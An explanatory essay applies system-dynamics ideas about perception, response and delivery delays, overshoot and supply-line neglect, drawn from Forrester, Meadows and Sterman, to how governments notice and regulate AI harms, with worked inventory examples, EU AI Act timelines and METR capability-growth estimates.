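# Delays in noticing and governing harm from AI

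## What are perception and response delays?

Perception and response delays hold up the correction of a change in the world. The perception delay is the time before anyone in charge reliably knows of the change, and the response delay is the time they then take to decide what to do about it. A driver braking for a red light goes through both. In *Limits to Growth* (Donella Meadows, Jørgen Randers and Dennis Meadows, 2004), the car normally stops just short of the light because the driver sees it at once, the foot moves quickly and the brakes respond immediately. If the driver's side of the windscreen fogs up, a passenger has to call out where the light is. The car can overshoot the light during that short lag unless the driver has slowed down to allow for it. It can also overshoot if the road is icy, the brakes take two minutes to work, or the driver refuses to believe the passenger.

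Governments dealing with artificial intelligence may be in a similar position. Companies release AI systems, some do harm, and regulators learn of the harm late and second-hand. How late they learn of it, and whether a clear warning would still come in time to be useful, are partly empirical questions. Asking them precisely requires a few terms, most of them from a field called system dynamics.

### Forrester, Meadows and Collingridge

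Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on feedback controls for radar antennas and gun mounts during the Second World War, then built early digital computers. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school, where he met managers from General Electric. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls that they were puzzled because their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts, then had to lay off half their staff a few years later. The business cycle did not fully explain these swings. Forrester tracked inventories, employees and orders by hand, calculating week by week how the company's own hiring and stocking policies would affect them. He found that employment could swing even if customers' orders never changed. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* dates the start of system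 dynamics to those calculations.

Donella Meadows (1941–2001), whose teachers included Forrester, was lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972). She and her co-authors asked how a growing population and economy would behave as they neared the limits of what the planet can supply and absorb. Most of the definitions below come from her textbook, which she drafted in 1993 and colleagues published after her death.

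David Collingridge worked in a different tradition, the social study of science and technology, from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that he wanted people outside the established interests to have more say over the direction of new technology. In his 1980 book, he argued that technology is hard to control because people at first know too little about its harms to justify restricting it, and by the time they know enough, restricting it is slow and expensive.

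### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains over time, such as water in a bathtub, cars on a dealer's lot or AI systems in use. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves the stock. Meadows (2009), in *Thinking in Systems*, writes the relation as plain bookkeeping:

$$\text{stock}(t) = \text{stock}(t - dt) + (\text{inflow} - \text{outflow}) \times dt$$

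Her bathtub starts with 50 gallons and drains at 5 gallons a minute. After five minutes someone opens the tap to 5 gallons a minute, and the level holds at about 25 gallons while water keeps running through the tub. Turning the tap changes the flow at once, but the level changes only as fast as water can run in or out.

A harm can continue after its source stops. Industry began making PCBs, oily chemicals used mostly to cool electrical equipment, in 1929. Many countries have banned them since the 1970s. Yet much of the total ever made was still in use or in abandoned equipment when Meadows, Randers and Meadows wrote, about three decades after the first bans. A rule against new releases of an AI system would likewise leave existing copies in use unless it covered those too.

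A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects its own inflows or outflows. In a balancing loop, the effect pushes the stock back towards a goal. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, and a driver does it when stopping at a stoplight. Regulation is also meant to be a balancing loop, in which officials find out when harm rises past what a society will accept and act to bring it down. In a reinforcing loop, the larger a stock is, the faster it grows. A bank deposit of $100 at 10 percent annual interest becomes about $314 in twelve years because each year's interest also earns interest. An AI company that spends its revenue on building and selling more AI systems is also in a reinforcing loop.

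Meadows lists several ways a balancing loop can fail. Information can arrive too late or in the wrong place, nobody may be able to interpret it, or the action that follows can be too weak. Delay is only one of these problems, and faster information would not help a regulator that has no power to act.

### Three delays at a car dealership

Meadows introduces the three delays in the chapter *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, using the example of a car dealer who wants enough cars on her lot to cover ten days of sales. Her customers then start buying 22 cars a day instead of 20.

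The perception delay is the time between a change and the moment those in charge reliably know of it. For the dealer it is five days, because she averages her sales over five days before she trusts a trend. She can see every sale as it happens, but on the first day she can't tell a lasting rise from a blip.

The response delay is the time between knowing of a change and deciding on a full correction. The dealer makes up only a third of any shortfall with each order, again in case the trend does not last, so a full adjustment takes about three days. The delivery delay is the time between a decision and its effect. For the dealer, it is the five days the factory needs to process and ship an order. For a law, it runs from adoption to enforcement.

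With all three delays in place, her inventory swings above and below its target, even though she has done nothing foolish. She chose the first two delays to avoid reacting to noise, and she can't control the third. Public authorities have the same good reason to wait for confirmation, but they also wait for worse reasons. *Limits to Growth* mentions inattention, faulty data, quarrelling bureaucracies and false theories about how a system responds. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of reason is behind a delay.

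No reform could eliminate the delays. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* points out that feedback can change only future behaviour, because whatever produced the information has already happened.

### From an AI capability to a change in behaviour

For AI, the sequence has eight events, with seven steps between them. An observer could in principle date each event. First, a company's model gains a capability. The company then releases a system that has it, harm occurs, and someone notices the harm. Next, the main parties agree on the cause, a legislature or agency adopts a rule, and an authority enforces it. Finally, developers and users change what they do.

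| Step | Delay | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to release | Perception | Outsiders may not know what the model can do |
| Release to harm | Perception | Effects appear as use spreads |
| Harm to notice | Perception | Reports must reach someone able to see a pattern |
| Notice to agreement on the cause | Perception | Investigators must rule out other explanations |
| Agreement to adoption of a rule | Response | Drafting, bargaining, voting |
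| Adoption to enforcement | Delivery | Transition periods and preparation |
| Enforcement to changed behaviour | Delivery, in the wider sense | Firms adapt, sometimes in unwanted ways |

Perception delay covers four of the seven steps because it is measured from when the capability arrives, and those in charge do not reliably know of that change until they know its effects. Other starting points are defensible, but counting from the first harm gives a much shorter perception delay for the same case, so two estimates are comparable only if they start from the same event. The steps also do not always come in this order. A company or government that tests a model before release can learn of a danger before it harms anyone, and a legislature can adopt a rule based on a forecast.

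Some parts of a perception delay are easier to shorten than others. *Limits to Growth* gives a lag of 10 to 15 years between the release of a chlorofluorocarbon molecule at ground level and the start of its damage to the ozone layer. Better reporting of damage would not have shortened that lag, because there was no damage yet to report. New technologies in general have a similar lag, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a legal analysis of Collingridge's dilemma, explains that their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life. Once harm has begun, how soon anyone notices it depends far more on who is looking. PCBs had been in production for 37 years when the researcher Søren Jensen reported in 1966 that they were widespread in the environment, and he found them in a study meant to detect a different chemical, DDT.

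AI regulators have mostly relied on monitoring after release to shorten the perception delay. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) calls this approach the dominant blueprint. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires monitoring of high-risk systems after they reach the market and reporting of serious incidents. The same paper notes that researchers have rarely checked whether such duties are triggered when a deployed system does harm. On its own, a duty to report is therefore weak evidence that the perception delay is short.

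The response delay starts once the parties agree on the cause. In practice, agreement and action often come together. *Limits to Growth* describes a delay of many years between the first observation of a problem and the date when all the important players accept both the problem and a common plan. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares a late part of this delay, the time between the proposal and enactment of US federal measures, with the pace of model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 fewer than 100 days after GPT-5. Legislation aimed at the risks of one model may therefore take effect when people are using its successors. The comparison is suggestive but can mislead, because a minor new version may not bring a new kind of risk and a well-drafted rule can cover many versions.

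Delivery delay is the easiest of the three to calculate from dates. The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024. With the amendments of July 2026, it applies in general from 2 August 2026, a little over two years later. The core requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems, almost three and a half years after the Act's date, and on 2 August 2028 for another, a little over four years after it. Authorities could not enforce the provisions before these dates, and a first penalty would come later.

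Changed behaviour is the hardest event to put a date on. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that the largest effects of a regulation may appear long after it comes into force, because the firms it covers learn and reorganise, and often shift a risk elsewhere instead of removing it. If so, an enforcement date marks when pressure on firms begins but is a poor guide to when harm decreases.

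### Liu's three lags

Shaoshan Liu's *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) divides the same period differently. Embodied AI is AI with a physical body, such as a warehouse robot or a humanoid. Public debate about it centres on lost jobs. Liu thinks the deeper risk is that governments may fail to detect and soften job losses, concentration of power and safety problems before these become entrenched. He treats this lag as a special form of the pacing problem, the gap between fast technical change and slower legal change, and splits it into three parts.

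Observational lag is the time it takes for the deployment of robots and its effects on people's tasks to become reliably visible. Liu's example is a warehouse where mobile robots take over internal transport while workers continue picking and packing. Nobody loses a job, so employment statistics don't change. The first signs may be pressure on wages or a change in hours. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment until support reaches the people affected.

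The most useful part of the scheme is its test for when a lag ends, which requires a substantive response. A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. If they did, a government could cut its measured delay to a few days by issuing a press release.

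Liu's observational lag roughly corresponds to perception delay, and institutional lag to response delay. Institutional lag ends with a formal review, even if the review produces no action, whereas a response delay lasts until someone decides on a full correction. Distributive lag starts when workers are affected, not when someone decides to help them, so it can overlap with both of the other lags, and adding the three would count some months twice. Liu has no separate term for the time between a law's adoption and its enforcement, which can last years, as the AI Act's calendar shows.

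He also warns against looking at time alone. A government may respond quickly to every deployment it can see and still be far behind if only a small share of deployments are reported. He therefore proposes remedies such as compulsory reporting and thresholds that trigger action.

Liu's evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. The large numbers in the paper, such as 295,045 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, are mostly for conventional machines. There is almost no direct data yet on robots that run on general AI models, and Liu treats their spread across the economy as a possibility. He also expects capital costs, safety certification and work on each site to slow that spread. These obstacles affect chatbots and software agents much less, so his reasons for expecting slow diffusion apply poorly to them. But the warehouse problem is fairly relevant to software, which can also take over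 part of a job without changing the job title.

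## Why does a delay make a system overshoot and swing?

When a correction takes effect late, the person who ordered it still sees the old problem and may order more corrections. Once they all take effect, their total is too large and the system overshoots its target. The person then has to correct in the other direction, with the same delay. Whether the swings fade or grow depends on both the length of the delay and how strongly people react, so a delay that makes one policy fail may be harmless under another.

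### Layoffs at General Electric

Employment at General Electric's appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle, according to the System Dynamics Society. Kleiner, in *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*, writes that managers traditionally blamed such swings on the business cycle, meaning changes in consumer demand that nobody could control. Forrester knew from his wartime control devices that such swings can occur without an outside cause. For example, a thermostat with a slow sensor leaves the heating on after a building is warm enough, then leaves the cooling on too long.

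Kleiner describes an episode in which retail sales of appliances rose 10 percent and shops ordered more to refill their shelves. The goods took weeks to come, and while the shops waited they ordered again. Distributors and wholesalers added to these orders in turn, so factory orders jumped 51 percent. After six months everything had arrived, and the shops had far too much. They cut their orders and returned stock, and factory production eventually fell to 3 percent below its starting level. Kleiner presents these as GE's own figures, although a clean 10 percent step looks more like a test run of Forrester's model.

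Forrester's hand calculations had shown only that GE's policies could produce swings. To check whether they had caused the real swings at the factory, he traced a series of bad ones back to the original orders from shops, week by week. He suggested that GE either remove a level of distributors or react more slowly to surges in orders.

The study grew into a field within five years. *Fons et origo* (Lane, 2022) traces it from a 27-page memo in 1956 through a *Harvard Business Review* article in 1958 to the book *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. The article introduced what people now call the bullwhip effect, in which a small change in sales grows into a large change in orders further up the supply chain. Two chapters of the book deal with a similar puzzle, a company with fairly steady demand but extreme swings in employment, inventory and unfilled orders. In a press release, MIT (1961) blamed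 the swings mostly on the company's own policies and credited Forrester with new policies that cut the swings in employment and production to about a third of their former size. MIT was publicising its own professor, and the figure may describe the computer model rather than the factory.

A. Battersby, who reviewed the book for a British operations research journal in 1963, supported its central message but thought Forrester was cavalier about estimating the numbers in his models. Lane considers the criticism thoughtful and still worth attention. It is serious because whether a loop swings at all can depend on those numbers.

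### How the dealer ends up with too many cars

The car dealer in Meadows's textbook shows why. Her target of ten days' sales is 200 cars at first, and it rises to 220 when customers start buying 22 cars a day instead of 20, after day 25. Meadows gives her this rule for each day's order:

$$\text{orders} = \text{perceived sales} + \frac{\text{desired inventory} - \text{inventory}}{\text{response delay}}$$

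Perceived sales are her five-day average, the response delay is three days and the delivery delay is five. Orders cannot fall below zero.

Meadows shows the results as graphs. The numbers here come from working through her equations day by day, with a plain moving average for perceived sales. For five days the factory keeps sending 20 cars a day while 22 leave, so by day 30 the lot is down to 190. The dealer, now sure that the rise in sales is real, is 30 cars short and orders 32: 22 to replace the day's sales and 10 towards the shortage. On day 31 the first enlarged order arrives, with only about 22 cars. Her shortage has hardly changed, so she orders almost 32 again.

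By day 35 she has 216 cars, almost as many as she wants, but about 142 more are on their way and she will sell only 110 before they have all arrived. On day 40 she has 248 cars, 28 too many. By then she has been cutting her orders for more than a week, and the smaller orders now start to arrive. Her stock falls to 194 cars on day 49, and she has to build it up again.

Her first idea for ending the swings is to react faster. The table shows what happens when she changes one number at a time.

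| Sales averaged over | Shortage corrected over | First low | Next peak | Next low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3 days | 190 | 248 | 194 |
| 2 days | 3 days | 190 | 248 | 193 |
| 5 days | 2 days | 190 | 267 | 146 |
| 5 days | 6 days | 189 | 227 | 218 |

Averaging sales over two days instead of five barely changes the swings in the dealer's inventory. In *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, Meadows finds them a bit worse, if anything. The average affects only the dealer's estimate of sales, which settles at 22 within days and stays there. The dealer can already count the cars on her lot whenever she likes, so a shorter average doesn't let her see them any sooner.

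If Meadows's car dealer corrects shortages over two days instead of three, her inventory swings much more widely. She orders more when stock is lowest, builds up a larger surplus, stops ordering for two days and then runs down to 146 cars. Correcting over six days nearly eliminates the swings. Her inventory goes only 7 cars over its target and soon settles. She had been reacting too quickly for a factory that takes five days to deliver, and she could steady her inventory without any change at the factory.

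Better information can do similar damage if people react to it too strongly. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) examines retailers who inflate their orders when they fear a shortage. When the retailers learned of a supplier's delivery delays in real time, they responded at once, and ordering became highly unstable. Ordering was more stable when the news came late, because the supplier had time to speed up production before the retailers overreacted.

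### How much delay is too much?

A single equation captures most of what happens to the dealer. Let $x$ be the gap between a stock and its target, and suppose that someone corrects it in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the gap that the person corrects per unit of time, and $\tau$ (tau) is the time between seeing the gap and the correction taking effect. The term $x(t-\tau)$ is the gap as it was $\tau$ ago, so the correction taking effect now is based on out-of-date information.

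The behaviour depends only on the product $k\tau$. If a gap stays the same size while people wait, they will have ordered corrections totalling $k\tau$ times the gap by the time the first one takes effect. At $k\tau = 2$, that is twice what they needed.

Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes how the outcome depends on $k\tau$. If $k\tau$ is at most $1/e$, about 0.37, a gap that had been constant closes smoothly without changing sign. Between $1/e$ and $\pi/2$, about 1.57, the stock overshoots and swings, but the swings die out. At $\pi/2$ the swings can continue forever at the same size, and above it they grow without limit.

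This example assumes a delay of five days and a gap that has been 100 for some time. The first correction takes effect on day 0, and negative numbers mean the stock has passed its target.

| $k$ per day | $k\tau$ | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.3 | 70 on day 5, 45 on day 10, 28 on day 15, 10 on day 25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 on day 5, −50 on day 10, +24 on day 22, −11 on day 34 |
| 0.4 | 2 | −150 on day 8, +208 on day 17, −287 on day 26 |

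All three rows have the same delay and differ only in the strength of the correction. That strength determines whether the system settles smoothly or swings more and more widely.

Both thresholds follow from fairly simple mathematics. Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives the lower one by looking for a solution that decays without swinging, $x = e^{\lambda t}$ with $\lambda$ a negative number. Putting this into the equation gives $\lambda = -ke^{-\lambda\tau}$, and writing $y$ for $\lambda\tau$ turns that into

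$$y e^{y} = -k\tau$$

The left side has a minimum of $-1/e$, at $y = -1$. If $k\tau$ is larger than $1/e$, no such $y$ exists, and a smooth return is impossible. Wang also shows that $k\tau = 1/e$ gives the fastest return without swings, so a gentler correction would slow the return without doing any more to prevent overshoot.

To find the upper threshold, suppose the gap swings forever at the same size, $x = \cos(\omega t)$, where $\omega$ sets the speed of the cycle. Its rate of change is $-\omega\sin(\omega t)$, which must equal $-k\cos(\omega t - \omega\tau)$ to satisfy the equation. The two match if $\omega = k$ and $\omega\tau = \pi/2$, so the threshold is $k\tau = \pi/2$. Each correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it is strongest just as the gap passes through zero, when no correction is needed. A full cycle lasts four times the delay, or 20 days if the delay is five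 days.

The dealer's lot swings with nearly this period, 19 days from one low to the next. Her $\tau$ is the five-day delivery delay, and her $k$ is one over her response delay. Correcting over three days gives $k\tau \approx 1.67$, over two days 2.5, and over six days 0.83. The equation therefore classifies the two-day and six-day policies correctly, since 2.5 is far above the upper threshold and 0.83 is well below it. The three-day policy is close to the threshold. By the equation its swings should grow slowly, but in the day-by-day calculation they shrink slowly, because she acts once a day rather than continuously. Either way, the swings would last a long time. They also can't grow without limit, since she cannot order fewer than zero cars.

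Real delays vary, and this changes the thresholds. Haskovec also considers random delays that follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. The system then returns smoothly only if $k$ times the average delay is at most 1/4, which is stricter than $1/e$. The upper threshold disappears because the equation becomes that of a spring with friction, whose swings always die out. The exact thresholds therefore apply only to a single fixed delay, but strong correction combined with a long delay produces overshoot in both versions.

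### Forgetting what is already on order

The delay equation implicitly assumes that whoever makes the corrections looks only at the gap and ignores corrections already on their way. The dealer's rule has the same flaw because it has no term for the supply line, the cars she has ordered but not yet received.

John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at MIT, thinks this omission is the real cause of the swings. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, argues that a swing needs a delay but that a delay alone does not force one. People have to ignore the delay at least partly, and go on ordering after they have ordered enough. His rule for how managers order has three parts. They replace what they expect to lose, add something to close the gap in their stock, and adjust for what is already in the supply line. In the form he tested on people, it reads

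$$O_t = \max\bigl(0,\; D_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta L_t)\bigr)$$

where $O_t$ is this week's order, $D_t$ is expected demand, $S_t$ is the stock in hand, $L_t$ is the supply line and $S'$ is the total that the manager wants in hand and on order together. The fraction $\alpha$ measures how aggressively the manager closes a gap, much like $k$. The weight $\beta$ is the share of the supply line that the manager takes into account. A manager with $\beta = 1$ counts a case on order as fully as a case on the shelf, and one with $\beta = 0$ forgets each order after placing it.

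Giving full weight to the supply line removes the swings, at least in the simple case. The uncovered gap, $u$, is the gap minus all corrections on their way. A delivery reduces the gap and the supply line equally, so only a new order changes $u$. If people order $k$ times the uncovered gap, then $du/dt = -ku$, which contains no delay. The uncovered gap therefore shrinks smoothly towards zero for any $k$ and any $\tau$, and the visible gap does the same $\tau$ later. Earlier, $k = 0.4$ and a five-day delay sent the gap from 100 to −150. With full weight on the supply line, the same values bring the gap down to about 14 five days after the first correction takes effect, and it never changes sign.

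The same change works for the dealer. Suppose she keeps her five-day average and still corrects over three days, but also counts the cars on order. Her lot still falls to 190 cars, because new orders take at least five days to arrive. It then climbs towards 220 without passing it. On day 40 she has about 219 cars, compared with 248 under her old rule.

Sterman distinguishes a swing in the stock from a temporary peak in the manager's orders, which is unavoidable. In one of his simulations, a factory's customers suddenly order 20 percent more. Each product takes eight weeks to make, so inventory has to fall at first, and the factory can rebuild it only by producing more than customers are buying. At the peak, it starts 42 percent more products than before the change, even though its managers account for those already in production. Inventory then rises smoothly to its new level and stays there.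 A burst of activity after a delay is therefore not by itself a sign of overreaction.

Many people fail to see this. Sterman and a colleague gave a simpler version to 225 graduate and executive students at MIT and asked them to sketch production over time after a 10 percent rise in orders. Only 44 percent drew production rising above orders at any point. Most drew it catching up with orders and stopping there, which would never replace the lost inventory.

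### The beer game

In the late 1950s, Forrester developed a board game about managing a supply line. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory that supply beer. Each week they fill the orders they receive, then place their own with the next player up the chain. Orders and shipments take time to arrive. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week and every unfilled order costs a dollar, and the team tries to keep its total cost low.

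Customers buy four cases a week at first, then switch without warning to eight and stay there. There are no strikes, price changes or limits on production, and the players can see all the stock on the board, including the beer in transit. Sterman stresses these simplifications because they remove the usual rational reasons for erratic orders. Nobody can gain, for example, by buying ahead of a price rise or by inflating an order to get a bigger share of a scarce product.

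First-time players typically have costs ten times the optimum. Stocks run out along the chain, a wave of orders grows at each stage on its way to the factory, and factory production peaks about 15 weeks after the single change in demand. The surplus then arrives, and players often order nothing for weeks. Factory production changes, on average, four times as much as customers' orders, and a full cycle takes 20 to 25 weeks.

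Sterman fitted his rule to the orders of 44 players, and it explained 71 percent of the variation. The average weight on the supply line, $\beta$, was 0.34. Only a quarter of the players took more than half of the supply line into account, and for a third of them the weight was indistinguishable from zero. One player running a factory had $\beta = 0$ and tried to make up 80 percent of any shortage each week, even though production took three weeks. In the delay equation, that gives $k\tau = 2.4$, well above the level at which swings grow.

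That experiment was small, with 44 players in eleven games. A player might also reasonably discount an order if she doubts her supplier will deliver, and four nervous players can unsettle each other. A second experiment addresses these concerns about other players because each participant played alone. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman (1989) had 49 people, including students, economists and several company presidents, manage an economy's capital-producing industry on a computer. Demand from other industries rose once, from 450 units to 500. Participants could see every relevant number on the screen and had no time limit.

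The best possible strategy restored balance in five periods and scored 19, where lower is better. The average score was 591, or 432 without one disastrous trial, which is still about 23 times the optimum. Even the best participant scored more than four times the optimum, and only four people restored balance within the 36 periods. The task was harder than the beer game in one respect, since the industry needs its own products to expand, so each order raised demand further. But teammates cannot explain the swings here, and orders responded detectably to the supply line in fewer than half of the trials.

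In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, Sterman points out that people learn from experience not to scald themselves in their own shower, because the feedback is swift and they know they caused it. He has little confidence that managers learn the same lesson in markets, where learning often takes longer than they stay in the job. He adds that most firms keep track of their own orders but tend to miss the total that all their competitors have ordered or are building, so an industry can overbuild even if each firm in it is careful.

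### Laws that have not yet taken effect

For a legislature, the supply line consists of rules already adopted but not yet in force. The AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, for example, will not apply until at least December 2027. Until then, reports of harm from such systems may look much as they would without the law, so a legislator who judges by those reports alone has a reason to add another.

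Suppose an AI product causes 90 more incidents a month than a society will accept. The legislature meets once a year, and each time it passes a law strong enough to remove a third of the excess it can see. Each law takes effect three years later. In each of its first three sessions, the legislature sees an excess of 90 and passes a law to remove 30, so together the three laws are already enough. But in the fourth session only the first law is working, so the legislature sees an excess of 60 and passes another law to remove 20. A year later it sees 30 and passes one to remove 10. Its laws will now remove 120 incidents instead of 90, and the surplus will take effect just after the problem seems to be solved. The result might be useful products that nobody can sell, or a backlash that leads to repealing too much. If the legislature had subtracted the effect of its pending laws from the visible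 excess, it would have removed 30, then 20, then about 13, and never more than 90 in total.

Legislators can look up which laws they have adopted and when each takes effect, so their supply line should be easy to count. Players of the beer game could see their supply lines too, yet they tended to give them too little weight. The total across governments and companies may be harder to count, as it is for firms in a market. A parliament may remember its own pending laws but overlook those of other governments, or the changes companies are making to comply early.

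A car on order almost always arrives as a car, but a pending law may turn out weaker than expected, or the legislature may postpone it. If so, a government that counted the law at full value will have corrected too little and left harm in place. The supply line should instead include pending rules at the effect they will probably have, which is often hard to know before anyone has enforced them. It is also an open question whether governments have over-corrected on AI. A legislature that rarely acts has a very small $k$ and runs little risk of over-correcting.

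Faster perception can help regulators more than the dealer's experience with her sales average suggests. She could always count her cars, but a regulator learns late about the harm itself, so the perception delay is part of $\tau$. If a government takes two years to notice a change in harm and three more to decide on a rule and bring it into force, $\tau$ is five years. If it also ignores its pending rules, it can correct only about 7 percent of the gap per year without overshooting, and its swings would grow if it corrected more than 31 percent. If it noticed the change at once, those limits would rise to about 12 and 52 percent.

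Correcting slowly, as the dealer learned to do, makes any of these delays safer, but it leaves people exposed to the harm for longer. Counting the supply line of pending rules allows a much faster correction with the same delay, provided those rules work. Both remedies are more reliable if the harm stays roughly constant while the response is on its way than if it is growing.

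## How much can grow while a response is on its way?

Three laws were enough for the legislature facing 90 excess incidents a month because the problem did not grow while the laws were pending. If the excess had doubled every year, it would have reached 720 a month by the time the first law took effect three years later. The harm from a delay therefore depends on how fast the problem grows as well as how long the delay lasts.

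### Three causes and four outcomes

To overshoot is to go past a limit without meaning to. *Limits to Growth* gives three causes, which it says are the same at any scale, from a person to the planet. Something grows or changes quickly, there is a limit to how far it can safely go, and the people trying to keep it within that limit notice or respond too late, or make a mistake.

The book then describes four ways a growing population can approach its carrying capacity, the largest population its surroundings can support indefinitely.

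| Outcome | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | The limit is far away, or rises faster than the population | The world economy for most of the past 200 years |
| Smooth levelling | Signals are prompt and accurate, and people respond quickly | A car stopping at a red light |
| Oscillation | Signals or responses are late, but the damage heals | Sawmills in New England |
| Collapse | Signals or responses are late, and the damage lowers the limit | Grassland that overgrazing turns into desert |

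Several times, New England's timber industry built more sawmills than the region's forests could supply. Loggers used up the commercial timber, mills closed, and the industry waited decades for the trees to grow back before building too many sawmills again.

Overshoot leads to collapse rather than oscillation when it causes erosion, which is damage that lowers the limit itself and may be permanent. On an overstocked pasture, animals can eat the grass down to the roots. Wind and rain then carry off the bare soil, the thinner soil grows less grass, and more soil is left bare. This reinforcing loop changes how large a correction is needed. Suppose a pasture can feed 100 sheep, and the flock reaches 130 before the owner notices. If the grass recovers quickly, selling 30 sheep is enough. If the pasture can now feed only 70, selling 30 leaves her with 100, which is still too many, and the soil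 keeps eroding.

People often can't tell in advance whether a system will erode. Soil can thin for years without affecting the harvest, so a farmer who watched only the harvest would see nothing wrong until the soil was shallower than the crop's roots. Norway's government bought up and retired fishing boats until coastal fish stocks could regenerate. But the North Atlantic cod fishery collapsed after centuries of sustainable fishing, according to *A Synopsis* by Meadows, Randers and Meadows.

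### Counting a delay in doublings

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage has a constant doubling time, the time it takes to double. If it starts at $Q_0$ and has doubling time $d$, then after time $t$ it is

$$Q(t) = Q_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Let $T$ be the whole delay, from the state of the world that people are reacting to until their correction takes effect. During that time the quantity grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$. To keep it from passing a limit $L$, people must therefore start responding when it is no higher than

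$$Q_{\text{start}} = \frac{L}{2^{T/d}}$$

The table compares two rates of growth. Something that triples every year doubles about every 7.6 months, and something that grows tenfold every year doubles about every 3.6 months.

| Delay | Growth at 3× a year | Start responding at | Growth at 10× a year | Start responding at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7× | 58% of the limit | 3.2× | 32% of the limit |
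| 1 year | 3× | 33% | 10× | 10% |
| 2 years | 9× | 11% | 100× | 1% |
| 3.5 years | 47× | 2% | about 3,200× | 0.03% |

The last delay is about as long as the gap between the date of the EU's AI Act and the start of its first core requirements for high-risk systems. With a two-year delay and tenfold annual growth, a response should start when the quantity is at 1 percent of its limit. Most people would probably not see a problem at that point, and those who did would have trouble proving it.

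Raising the limit adds surprisingly little time, because doubling $L$ delays reaching it by only one doubling time. For example, World3, the computer model behind *Limits to Growth*, simulates the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In one run, Meadows and colleagues doubled the world's natural resources and assumed better technology for extracting them. Industry then grew for only 20 years longer before pollution and food shortages made it decline. World industrial output had doubled about every 19 years between 1930 and 2000, so doubling the resources added roughly one doubling time. The close match may be partly luck, since the run changed more than one assumption.

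The formula assumes that growth is steady and that the response stops it completely. If growth slows by itself, people can start responding later. If the response only slows growth, or if harm continues after its source stops, they have to start earlier.

### What doubles every 3.6 months?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs, and models that succeed are usually several times faster. To find a model's horizon, researchers run it on many tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then fit a curve of success against human time and find where it crosses 50 percent.

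The tasks used to measure a model's horizon are self-contained and a computer can usually score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to check. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do half of all two-hour jobs. Success also varies among test tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

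Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The growth factor for a one-year delay is

$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

and for two years it is about 100. If the trend continues, a 27-hour horizon would become about 270 hours after one year, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. After two years it would be about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

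These numbers measure the length of tasks, not harm. Nobody has located a horizon at which AI becomes too dangerous to manage, and there may not be a single one. Harm could grow at a different rate from the horizon. If harm rose with the square of the horizon, it would double every 1.8 months, and if it rose with the square root, every 7.2 months. It could also depend mainly on how many people use a model and what they let it do. The calculation shows how much a delay could matter, but it doesn't give a deadline for responding.

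In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent change either way would put growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold over one year, and between about 67-fold and 170-fold over two years. The horizons themselves were much less certain. One possible systematic error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but growth is so fast that this would shift the date of any given horizon by only about four months. METR may also have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that could change the doubling time too.

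A longer horizon may also be a poor guide to how much more capable a model is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' horizons are now longer than 30 minutes. Beyond that point, difficulty rises fairly evenly each time the human time is multiplied by the same amount, which makes the recent trend easier to interpret than the earlier one. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so even a very regular curve can't show how much capability has grown.

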